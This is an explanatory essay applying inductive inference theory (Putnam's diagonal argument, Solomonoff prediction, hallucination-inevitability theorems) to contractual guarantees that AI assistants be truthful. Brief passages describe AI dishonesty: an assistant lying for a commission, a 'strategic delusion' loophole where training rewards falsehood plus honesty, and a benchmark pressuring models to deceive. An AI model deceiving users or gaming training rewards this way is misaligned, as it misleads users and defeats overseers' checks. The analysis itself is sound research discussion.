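# What inductive inference theory implies for guarantees of truthful AI assistants

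## What a guarantee of truthfulness has to specify

Inductive inference theory, which philosophers mostly call formal learning theory, is the mathematical study of how a learner can reach a correct general conclusion from a growing but always finite set of observations. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the cognitive scientist E. Mark Gold arrived at its central idea independently in the 1960s. Gold wanted to model how people acquire a language. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proved theorems about which problems a learner can solve, how often it must change its conclusion, and whether anyone can tell when it has finished.

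Current AI assistants are also learners. Developers train a language model on a large amount of text and feedback, and the model then answers questions that did not come up in training. A promise that the assistant will tell the truth is therefore a claim about inductive inference.

Some government contracts already include such promises. In December 2025, Vought (2025), the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to hold vendors of large language models to two principles, one of which is that a model "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". As evidence, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary card on the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. Benchmark scores for honesty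 or accuracy are optional, and Vought sets no error rate that would count as a breach. A commentary at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objected that vendors may evaluate themselves. It also called the requirement unclear, and the first unclear term is "truthful".

### Truthful and honest

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that everyday speech runs together, and added another to connect them. In their ideal forms, with S standing for any statement, the definitions are:

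- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. An assistant might come to believe from its training text that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a claim that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would repeat. If the assistant told a user this, it would be honest but would be stating a falsehood.

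A statement can also be dishonest but true by luck. For example, an assistant that earns a commission on tolls might believe a bridge is closed but tell a driver it is open. If the bridge reopened an hour ago, the statement is true, but the assistant was still dishonest in making it. Such luck is unlikely to last over many statements, which is presumably why Evans and colleagues hold that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, though not the other way round.

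*Truthful AI* recommends enforcing truthfulness rather than honesty. One reason is that honesty depends on what a system believes, and it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something. The paper suggests ascribing whatever beliefs predict the system's competent behaviour and correspond naturally to the computations behind it. Another reason is a loophole the paper calls "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for stating some falsehood and for being honest, the system can collect both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

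Researchers have nonetheless found ways to measure honesty and accuracy separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a neutral prompt to elicit a model's belief and another to pressure the model to deceive. It scores honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Accuracy in this sense is roughly what Evans and colleagues mean by "undeluded". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly divides false outputs into dishonesty (the system asserts something contrary to what it believes) and incompetence (it failed to form an accurate belief).

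Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reject this narrow notion of honesty in *Honesty and Its Limits*. They borrow an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Mary is truthful and honest by the definitions above, yet anyone would call her answer dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty is a matter of giving others good reason to trust one's cooperation. Evans and colleagues had already used "broadly truthful" for a system that also avoids misleading people with true statements, but they set the notion aside as too vague to enforce. The narrow notion is the workable one for a mathematical guarantee because it only requires comparing outputs with facts, but such a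 guarantee does not exclude answers like Mary's.

Under the narrow definition, an assistant that never states anything is also perfectly truthful, as Evans and colleagues concede. A useful guarantee must therefore also require the assistant to say something, and this requirement makes the theory of learning relevant.

### The learning model and the ravens

*Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) introduces the model with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether all ravens are black. Four components are enough to describe her problem.

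A *world* is a complete division of statements into true and false. The ornithologist does not know which world is actual, but her background knowledge excludes some, and the rest make up the *class of worlds*. The *data stream* is the endless sequence of observations she would make if she went on forever; at any moment she has only a finite opening stretch of it. A *learner* is a rule that assigns a conjecture, or the response "no conjecture yet", to every such finite stretch. The definition does not restrict how the rule works internally, so a learner can be a person, a statistical procedure or a neural network.

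The learner succeeds on an infinite data stream if at some stage its conjecture is correct and it never changes that conjecture afterwards. It is reliable for a class of worlds if it succeeds on every data stream that the class permits. This is usually called *identification in the limit*.

The ornithologist could follow either of two rules. Under the bold rule, the ornithologist conjectures "all ravens are black" on seeing a first black raven, and switches permanently to "not all ravens are black" on seeing a raven of another colour. Under the sceptical rule, the ornithologist conjectures only what the observations logically entail. Both rules lead to the right answer if a raven of another colour ever appears, but only the bold rule is reliable. If every raven is black, the bold rule gives the right answer from the first raven onwards, while the sceptical rule never gives an answer, because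 no finite number of black ravens entails that the next one is black.

We can be certain before the first observation that the bold rule will eventually settle on the right answer, but we may never be certain that it has already done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry reaches the truth. The definition requires only that for every data stream there is a stage after which the rule's answers are all correct. That stage may differ from stream to stream, and no single stage need work for all of them. For example, if the first white raven is the thousandth bird, the bold rule gives 999 false answers and is right from then on, but if it is the millionth, the rule gives 999,999 false answers first.

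The ranking of the two rules reverses when we treat them as policies for an assistant. An assistant that follows the sceptical rule never states a falsehood about ravens in any world, whereas one that follows the bold rule may state one for years. Even in this very small problem, no rule is certain both to learn the truth and to avoid falsehood.

### Five things to fix

In a survey of language learning, Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, list what any formal learning model has to specify: the possible targets, the learners under consideration, the information a learner receives, the hypotheses in which it can express its conjectures, and the criterion of success. For a guarantee about an assistant the list needs some adapting, mainly because somebody is going to rely on the result. Such a guarantee has to fix:

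1. which statements it covers;
2. which worlds it allows for;
3. what data the learner gets;
4. what counts as success;
5. who can tell whether success has come.

(The choice of learners matters too. For the moment any rule counts, including rules that no computer program could carry out.)

How hard it is to keep the promise "the assistant will learn to tell the truth" depends on which questions it covers. A pocket calculator can keep it for multiplication, but keeping it for the long-term safety of new drugs would require the assistant to be right about matters on which no one yet has the data. Vought's wording covers prompts that seek "factual information or analysis", and "analysis" alone includes much that people dispute.

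The class of worlds the guarantee covers affects its meaning even more, and is the item most often left unstated. A guarantee that covers only one world is empty. Lange and colleagues note that a learner that always returns the same hypothesis "learns" the one target that hypothesis describes. Similarly, an assistant with a fixed list of answers would satisfy a one-world guarantee. Each world added to the class makes the guarantee stronger and harder to meet, and if the actual world is outside the class, the guarantee does not apply.

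The class can also determine what a good learner should conjecture from given data. Schulte shows this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before a critical time, or blue and not examined before then. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or all are grue for some critical time. After seeing only green emeralds, a reliable learner that minimises its changes of mind may then conjecture only that all emeralds are green. With other classes of possibilities, the same kind of analysis leads to "all are grue" from the same data.

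A guarantee has to specify what counts as success. The wording "will learn to" allows errors at first, while "shall be truthful" does not. The bold rule would satisfy the first wording but violate the second. Criteria in between could limit the total number of false statements or their frequency.

Another question is who can tell whether the guarantee is being met. A guarantee may be sound and still be of little use to a buyer who needs to know when to start trusting the answers. Lange and colleagues note that it is, in general, undecidable whether a learner has reached its final hypothesis. Vought relies on vendors' documents and user reports, but users can report only the falsehoods they recognise.

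### The one-falsehood example

A problem simpler than any real assistant faces shows most of these differences. Suppose there is an endless list of statements s1, s2, s3 and so on. For example, sn could be the statement "lamp n works" for an endless string of lamps. We know in advance that at most one lamp is faulty, so either all the statements are true (world W0) or exactly one, si, is false (world Wi).

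| World | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | all later statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| W1 | false | true | true | true | true |
| W2 | true | false | true | true | true |
| W3 | true | true | false | true | true |

The table continues downwards without end, with one row for each possible place of the falsehood.

The learner might receive *positive data*, a stream in which every true statement eventually appears and no false one does, in any order and possibly with repetitions. In W3, the stream could begin with s1, s2, s4, s5 or with s9, s1, s1, s4, but s3 never appears. Alternatively, the learner might receive *labelled data*, a stream in which every statement eventually appears, marked true or false. In W3, this stream eventually includes s3, marked "false".

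With labelled data, the example works like the raven problem. The learner conjectures W0 until a statement arrives marked false, then switches to the corresponding world. It changes its mind at most once and is certain to end up right. With positive data, no rule is certain to settle on the actual world, because a missing statement may be false or may just not have arrived yet. A small change in the data would make success possible again. If the true statements had to arrive in numerical order, each exactly once, then s4 arriving directly after s2 would show that s3 is false.

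Changing the criterion of success has an equally large effect. If the data are still positive and in arbitrary order, but the guarantee is only that the assistant will make at most one false statement in its entire existence, an assistant can meet it in every world of the class by asserting s1, s2, s3 and so on in turn, without looking at its data. "The assistant will learn to tell the truth" could therefore describe a guarantee that no learner can meet or one that an assistant can meet without learning anything. The later checks return to this example under both readings.

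### What the model leaves out

In the model, every statement is either true or false. Evans and colleagues also start from a common-sense view of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but they point out that often nobody knows whether a statement is false. Their proposed standard concerns *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The one-falsehood example has no counterpart to likelihood or negligence.

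Unlike an assistant, the learner also has no prompt to answer and produces conjectures or statements of its own accord. Mary's reply is misleading because of John's question, and without a question a true statement cannot be evasive or irrelevant. A theorem about true outputs therefore covers less than Vought's contracts require.

Finally, time is unlimited, so an assistant could mislead its users for a century and still satisfy a guarantee of identification in the limit. Schulte reports an old objection by the philosopher Wesley Salmon that illustrates the problem. Suppose a rule for estimating how often a coin lands heads gives 100 percent for the first thousand tosses, whatever the outcomes, and the observed frequency after that. In the limit, this rule does exactly as well as one that was sensible from the start. More generally, a reliable learner remains reliable if we replace its conjectures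 on any finite stretch of data with nonsense.

Unlimited time makes the learner's task easier, so if no rule succeeds even on an endless stream, none will succeed by a deadline. Requiring success on every permitted stream, with the data in any order, makes the task harder, and actual training data may be much easier to learn from than the worst permitted stream. So when a theorem rules out a guarantee, we should check whether its proof depends on an adversarial ordering of the data, as it does for positive data in the one-falsehood example.

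## Checking for a claim to learn everything: Putnam's argument

The most ambitious guarantee for a learning assistant would be that it eventually learns whatever regularity the data contain, with no restriction on the class of possible worlds. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can meet this guarantee. A method is computable if a program that always finishes can carry it out. Putnam's proof does not rely on an awkward ordering of the data, because the items arrive one by one in a fixed order. After each prediction, the learner finds out whether it was right.

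Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on a new form of inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Carnap wanted to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *On Inductive Logic*, he called this the "degree of confirmation" and treated it as a logical relation between two sentences. He assigned a starting probability to every sentence of a simple formal language and derived all later probabilities from these.

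Putnam regarded such an assignment as the design of a learning machine, as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. If there were one correct assignment, a computer that followed it would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. Putnam thought this absurd, since it would mean that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

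### Two conditions and a construction

Suppose the data are an endless row of items, each either 1 or 0. Item n could record whether the nth raven is black or whether statement sn is true. A pattern is computable if some program can work out the nth item from the number n. Putnam's argument, in the form that Sterkenburg and others now give it, concerns two conditions on a method that assigns a probability to the next item:

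- detection: if the items follow a computable pattern, then from some point on the method always gives the actual next item a probability above one half;
- computability: a program can work out the method's probabilities from the items so far.

Both requirements look reasonable. Putnam thought that working scientists would sooner or later notice any computable pattern, so a formal reconstruction of their reasoning should detect it too. And nobody can use a method that no program can carry out.

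No method satisfies both conditions. Given any computable method, we can construct a sequence one item at a time. If the method assigns a probability above one half to the first item being 1, we make that item 0. Otherwise, we make it 1. We then give the method this item as input and choose each later item by the same rule. The method never assigns the actual next item a probability above one half. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the method and applying the rule. The method therefore fails the detection condition. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

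Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a good test case for Putnam's construction. After s ones in n items, the rule assigns probability (s+1)/(n+2) to the next item being 1.

| Items so far | Probability that the next is 1 | Next item |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, an obvious pattern. Laplace's rule misses this pattern because it only counts ones and ignores their order. Its probabilities do approach one half, the correct proportion of ones. But if we turn them into yes-or-no predictions, with "1" for a probability above one half and "0" otherwise, every prediction is wrong.

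We could try to fix this by adding a check for alternation. Suppose that when at least two items have arrived and they have alternated so far, the new rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the alternation will continue, and that it otherwise follows Laplace. The construction now yields 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The third item breaks the alternation, so the new check no longer applies, even though the sequence alternates from the fifth item onwards. We could add another check for sequences that start alternating late, but the resulting rule would still be computable, so the construction would produce a sequence on which it fails.

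Probabilities can be irrational, and a program that can only approximate a number cannot always tell whether that number is above one half. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, therefore approximates each probability to within one sixth and chooses the next item from the approximation. On the resulting sequence, the method's expected share of errors is at least one third at every stage. Another computable predictor, which has the sequence built in, makes no errors on it. Putnam's argument therefore rules out a single computable method that learns every computable pattern, but each pattern still has a computable method that predicts it.

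### Putnam's own version, and an assistant that may stay silent

Putnam's original construction contradicts the method less often. It starts with a run of 1s and continues it until the method predicts another 1 with probability above one half. It then inserts a 0, starts a new run of 1s, and repeats the process. If the method satisfies the detection condition, every run must end, because in an endless run of 1s the method would eventually have to predict a 1 with probability above one half. The finished sequence therefore contains infinitely many 0s, each at a point where the method predicted a 1.

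This version assumes less about the method. We need not be able to calculate its probabilities exactly, as long as we can recognise at some point that one of them has passed one half. (Against Laplace's rule, it produces the alternating sequence again.)

The same argument applies to an assistant that may decline to answer. Suppose the assistant has seen the correct labels of s1 to sn and can either predict the label of the next statement or say nothing. We make the next statement false if the assistant asserts that it is true, and true otherwise. If the assistant never stops making such assertions, it states infinitely many falsehoods. If it eventually stops, every later statement is true and the assistant never learns this.

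So for every computable assistant, however cautious, there is a computable world in which it either keeps stating falsehoods forever or misses the simplest possible pattern. Raising the confidence threshold can change which failure occurs, but at least one will still occur in some computable world.

### Is the sequence too contrived to matter?

Carnap replied that his published systems assumed no order among the items, so Putnam's patterns could not arise in them. For languages with an order, he would consider only "laws of finite span", under which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam had given the example of a law that the items at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, but Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could establish it.

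Carnap's reply does not save Laplace's rule, because alternation is a law of finite span, with each item depending only on the one before. But the reply does suggest a legitimate solution, which is to guarantee learning only for laws of finite span. A program can list all exact laws of this kind and always predict with the first one on the list that fits the data so far. If one of these laws holds, the program will settle on a correct law after finitely many errors. The diagonal construction still yields a sequence on which this program fails, but that sequence follows no law of finite span, so the guarantee does not cover it.

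Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence constructed to make a predictor fail is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing its answers. A very simple predictor such as Laplace's rule therefore fails on a very simple sequence. The bound is much less worrying for a predictor that takes up many gigabytes, since the sequence may take as many gigabytes to describe and resemble nothing users care about. Such a sequence could still turn up in practice if someone had a copy of the predictor and did the opposite of what it predicted, as an opponent in a guessing game would.

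Putnam believed that ordinary science satisfies both conditions. Scientists keep proposing hypotheses, and they use the first one proposed that fits the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. If a program generates the supply, the program and the method together are computable and the diagonal argument applies to them, so no program can generate a supply that includes every computable pattern. A probabilistic method like Carnap's would also succeed equally well with the same supply.

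I find no good answer to this objection on Putnam's behalf, and it matters for assistants that work alongside people. A developer might argue that human researchers will suggest whatever hypotheses the assistant cannot generate. The guarantee would then depend on people eventually thinking of every computable pattern, and nobody has evidence that they will.

### The Solomonoff-Levin predictor

A more serious attempt to escape Putnam's argument began in 1964, when Ray Solomonoff set out to describe a system of prediction at least as good as any other. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970. Their predictor satisfies the detection condition, but it is not fully computable.

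Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. In symbols,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum is over all programs p that make the computer output a string beginning with x, leaving out any program whose opening part would already do so. A program of 10 bits contributes 1/1024, and one of 20 bits contributes about a millionth, so strings that short programs can produce get most of the probability. After seeing x, the predictor gives the next item a probability of M(x1)/M(x) of being 1, where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

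This predictor learns every computable pattern. Some program generates the pattern and contributes a fixed amount w to M(x) for every opening stretch x of the pattern, however long, so M(x) never falls below w. The product of all the probabilities that the predictor gave to the items that actually came is at least M(x), so it never falls below w either. But each time the predictor gives the actual item a probability of one half or less, the product shrinks by at least half. If w is 2^(−100), this can happen at most 100 times.

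Laplace's rule has no such lower bound. The probabilities it assigns to the first six items of the alternating sequence multiply to 1/140, and the product keeps shrinking towards zero as the sequence continues.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the general version of this bound, which covers random patterns as well as fixed ones. The bound compares the predictor with any other in its class and holds for every sequence.

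M(x) is difficult to calculate because we would have to know, for every program, whether it will ever output x, and some programs run forever without doing so. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's contribution when that program outputs x. The running total rises towards M(x), but we can never tell how much is still missing. Numbers that a program can approximate from below in this way are called semi-computable.

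Levin accepted semi-computable probabilities because they seem to avoid diagonal arguments. We can prove by a diagonal argument that no program can list all the computable functions that always return a number. If a program listed them as f1, f2, f3 and so on, the function g(n) = fn(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return a number, yet it would differ from every function on the list. A program can list all computable functions if we include those that return nothing for some inputs, and g then causes no contradiction because fn(n) may have no value. Levin enlarged the class of probability assignments in a similar way. The larger class includes M itself, and M is at least a fixed fraction of every other member.

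### Why the diagonal argument returns

Sterkenburg objects that a learner needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), not just M(x), to predict anything. A program can approximate both M(x1) and M(x) from below, but as the two approximations rise, their ratio may go up or down.

Sterkenburg uses Putnam's original construction to prove that the ratio is not semi-computable. Suppose a program could approximate the predictor's probabilities from below. We apply the program to longer and longer runs of 1s until one of its estimates of the probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns the sequence of all 1s. The estimates only rise, so the true probability also exceeds one half. We then add a 0 and start a new run. Repeating these steps produces a computable sequence on which the predictor keeps being wrong. This contradicts the earlier result that the predictor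 learns every computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

The predictor is only limit-computable, a notion Putnam studied in 1965 under the name "trial and error". A program can produce estimates that approach the right probability, but we cannot tell at any stage how close they are or whether they are too high or too low.

Counting all limit-computable methods as possible learning machines does not yield a best one either, because for every limit-computable predictor, the simple construction gives a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same holds at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard ranking of problems by how far they are from being computable.

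In practice, anyone using the Solomonoff-Levin predictor would have to stop improving an estimate at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make that decision, no computer can carry out the procedure.

The theorem that the ideal predictor learns every computable pattern still holds. Sterkenburg refutes the further claim that the predictor is the best of all possible learning machines. It is not a machine anyone could build, and if we widen the class of "machines" enough to include its predictions, that class has no best member.

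### Computable approximations

Defenders of the Solomonoff-Levin predictor often say that it is an ideal which real systems can approximate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this defence conflicts with their reply to another objection, that the predictor depends on the choice of universal computer. On some choices, ten 0s followed by endless 1s counts as simpler than endless 0s. Defenders usually reply that all versions of the predictor come to agree as data accumulate, but computable approximations do not always do so, so defenders cannot have both eventual agreement and computability.

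Putnam's construction helps explain why. It builds a sequence against a computable method so that the method gives each actual item a probability of at most one half. The method therefore gives the first n items together a probability of at most 2^(−n), and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Another computable method may have given the same sequence a high probability from the start, so the two methods need not agree when that sequence occurs.

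The point bears on the argument by Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, that training a language model approximates M and that predicting the next word approximates the Solomonoff-Levin predictor. To explain why models learn from examples in a prompt, Wan and Mei cite the theorem that M's predictions converge to any computable source of data.

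But the theorem does not carry over to the models. M converges because the probability it assigns is always at least a fixed fraction of the probability assigned by any computable alternative. Wan and Mei prove that their computable substitute is at most M, but convergence requires a lower bound. They also argue that the substitute gets closer to M as training improves, but any actual model is computable at every stage of training and so fails to learn some computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that "approximates M" is a very weak description, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal computer.

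### Languages that include arithmetic

So far, the items have been simple ones and zeros. Real questions need a richer language, and Putnam, in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, had already discussed the complaint that Carnap's system covered only very simple ones. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask what happens if the language can express at least ordinary arithmetic, as almost any scientific theory requires. They begin with axioms that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982:

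1. A sentence that must be true when the arithmetical symbols have their usual meaning has probability 1. This includes every truth of arithmetic.
2. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.
3. The probability that some number has a given property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it.

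Mercier and colleagues show that no probabilities satisfying these axioms are even arithmetically definable, which means that no formula of arithmetic can specify them. All computable and limit-computable functions are definable in this sense, so these probabilities are neither computable nor limit-computable. Under the axioms, true sentences of arithmetic have probability 1 and false ones have probability 0. A formula that specified the probabilities would therefore also specify which sentences of arithmetic are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

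The third axiom still forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0, even if we weaken the first axiom to cover only what follows from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can prove or refute simple claims about particular numbers. The third axiom then fixes the probability of "some number has this property" from the individual cases, and repeating this step covers every sentence of arithmetic.

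Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the third axiom and require only that provable sentences have probability 1 and that probabilities add up for sentences that provably exclude each other. Some probability assignments that meet these weaker requirements are definable. We can construct one by going through all sentences in order and accepting each one unless its negation follows from Peano arithmetic and the sentences already accepted. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Averaging several such assignments gives values in between.

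These probabilities are limit-computable, but none that meet the weaker requirements are computable. If a program could calculate them, it could go through the sentences and choose each one or its negation, keeping the joint probability of its choices above zero. Its choices would consistently answer every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for any program. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities no real substitute, because nobody can tell how far an estimate is from its final value.

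Unlike Putnam's argument, this result does not depend on learning from observations, because the requirements include certainty about every theorem before the first observation arrives. No person or assistant is certain of theorems that nobody has proved yet, so the natural solution is to relax this requirement. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Logical induction, a computable method whose probabilities for provable sentences approach 1 over time, relaxes the requirement in another way.

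An assistant could also state only those sentences of arithmetic that it has proved. If the axioms are true, it would never state a falsehood about arithmetic, but there would be truths it could never state. A guarantee that covers mathematics has to allow for such gaps or for errors.

### Running the check

Readers can check a guarantee that an assistant will learn the truth by asking whether it specifies a class of worlds and whether the learner is allowed more computation than the patterns it must learn. If the guarantee covers every computable pattern and the learner is a computer program, the guarantee is false, and better training cannot make it true.

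Leshem's main result is an example of a guarantee that passes this check. The class consists of primitive recursive predictors, roughly those whose programs fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. Such programs always finish, and a computer can recognise them by their form, so it can list them all. The class is very large and includes every predictor with a fixed, finite memory. Leshem constructs a computable predictor that gradually adds predictors from the list and averages their predictions, giving less weight to those that have made more errors.

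For any sequence, the expected number of errors in N predictions exceeds that of predictor number e on the list by at most

e(e+1)/2 + √N × (ln((e+1)(e+2)) + 0.43).

For predictor number 10 and a million predictions, this comes to about 5,400 extra errors, or roughly half a percent. As N grows, the percentage shrinks towards zero. If a primitive recursive program generates the data, the overall error rate also goes to zero, because some predictor on the list makes no errors.

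Leshem also proves that the combined predictor cannot be primitive recursive. If it were, running it and reversing its answers would produce a primitive recursive sequence that it predicts badly but that one of the listed predictors always gets right. The guarantee is possible only because the combined predictor can use computations unavailable to the predictors it competes with.

The class can also be limited by complexity, but Legg proves that a predictor which learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must itself be at least about n bits long. A predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, but Legg's design for it includes the number of programs of up to n bits that go on producing output forever, and there is no general procedure for calculating this number. We can therefore know that a suitable predictor exists without being able to build it. Legg also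 shows that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of such predictors. This is a problem for anyone who wants a proof that a particular powerful assistant will learn what its developer promises.

A learner for a small class may need hardly any computation. In the one-falsehood example, an assistant that calls every statement true makes at most one error. Putnam's construction, applied to this assistant, produces a world where every statement is false, which is outside the class because no world in the class has more than one false statement.

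## Applying the same check to language models

Putnam's argument applies to any computable method, including a language model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a theorem of the same kind about language models and concludes that nobody can eliminate their hallucinations, meaning their false outputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikipedia treats such results as a fundamental limit and that one journalist took them to show that hallucinations "can't be stopped". The theorem does not rule out every guarantee of truthfulness, because it covers only models that answer every question and allows the truth to be whatever makes the model fail.

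### The construction

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function that returns one string for every input string, regardless of how the model works internally. They also assume a truth function that gives the only correct answer to each question. During training, the model receives questions with their correct answers, one pair at a time, and each pair may change the model's state. By their definition, the model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong in every state. A model that answered every question correctly at any stage of training would therefore not count as hallucinating.

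Take a family of models that some program can list one after another. Each model has endlessly many states, but the program can interleave them into a single list m1, m2, m3 and so on. All possible questions also form a list q1, q2, q3 and so on. We now choose the correct answer to q1 so that m1 gets it wrong, the correct answer to q2 so that m2 gets it wrong, and so on down the list. Suppose, for example, that all answers are whole numbers:

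| | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of m1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Answers of m2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Answers of m3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers of m4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Truth that forces one error each | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Truth that forces endless errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In the first truth function, the correct answer to q1 is one more than m1's answer, the correct answer to q2 is one more than m2's, and so on. Each state is then wrong at least once, although m1 is right about q4 and m3 about q1. To force infinitely many errors, we make the correct answer to each question qn differ from the answers that m1 through mn give to it. The last row uses the smallest number that none of them gives. Now m1 is wrong about every question, m2 is wrong from q2 onwards, and m3 from q3 onwards.

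The states result from training on the truth function that we are defining, but Xu and colleagues avoid circularity by how they number the states. A state that results from j training examples has at least j other states before it on the list, so we have already fixed its training examples when we reach it.

The construction for endless errors needs many possible answers. If a question allows only yes or no and two models disagree, no answer contradicts both. We can instead contradict one model per question and return to each model again and again: m1 on q1, m1 on q2, m2 on q3, then m1, m2 and m3 on the next three questions, and so on. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, attempt a schedule like this, but they choose the model for question k by the formula k mod (k+1). This always equals k, so their truth function contradicts each model only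 once. Their theorem is still true, since the schedule above proves it.

### Which models can be on the list

Another mistake in the same paper affects what the theorem means. Mohsin and colleagues correctly state the theorem for any family that a program can list. But their proof begins by listing "all computable LLMs" and says a program can produce this list because the set of computable models is countable, meaning that we can number its members. A set can be countable even if no program can list its members.

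In this case no program can list all the models, because the truth function built from the list would itself be a computable model missing from it. The same argument shows that no program can list all the computable functions that always return a number. Mohsin and colleagues come close to seeing the problem when they remark that the truth function must lie outside the listed models. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) make the same mistake in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, where they claim both an exhaustive list of models and a computable truth function built from it.

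Xu and colleagues avoid it by applying the construction to families that a program can list, such as models that run in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A program can list these by giving every candidate program a step limit and a default answer to use if it doesn't finish in time. For computable models in general, they take one model at a time, so the truth function depends on the model. Suzuki and colleagues cover all computable models with one truth function, but they use a numbering that no program can produce and do not claim that the function is computable.

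| Models covered | Truth function that defeats them |
|---|---|
| any family that a program can list | one computable function for the whole family |
| any single computable model | a computable function that depends on the model |
| all computable models together | one function, which is not computable |

As with Putnam's patterns, every computable truth still has some computable model that gets it right. In the polynomial-time case, for example, a slower program can correctly answer all the questions that the listed models get wrong.

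### From a possible truth to the actual one

Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate because the formal world in their proof "is a part of the real world". This inference has a gap. They prove that each model fails on some possible truth, but nobody has shown that the actual truth is the one constructed to make a given model fail.

For some subjects, other arguments close this gap. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes. These questions have definite answers in the actual world. Mohsin and colleagues show that any computable model that always answers them must be wrong on infinitely many. If it made only finitely many errors, adding a table of corrections would produce the program that Turing proved impossible. They add that users do ask whether a loop in their code will end. But most such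 loops are easy to analyse, and the theorem does not identify a loop from ordinary work on which a given model will fail.

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues find a similar obstacle in very simple arithmetic. In their example, a patient must receive a total dose of 1 as quickly as possible from two treatments that deliver the drug at different rates. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, which takes two seconds if the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second.

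The difficulty arises when the question describes each rate by a program that prints ever closer approximations to it. If the two rates differ, an assistant can compare the approximations until it sees which is larger. If they are equal, any division between the treatments is correct, but the assistant can never confirm from the approximations that they are equal. The collection of problems contains only one with equal rates, so if each problem comes in a single fixed wording, an assistant can store the answer to that one and calculate the rest without ever being wrong. But Bastounis and colleagues prove that an assistant that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

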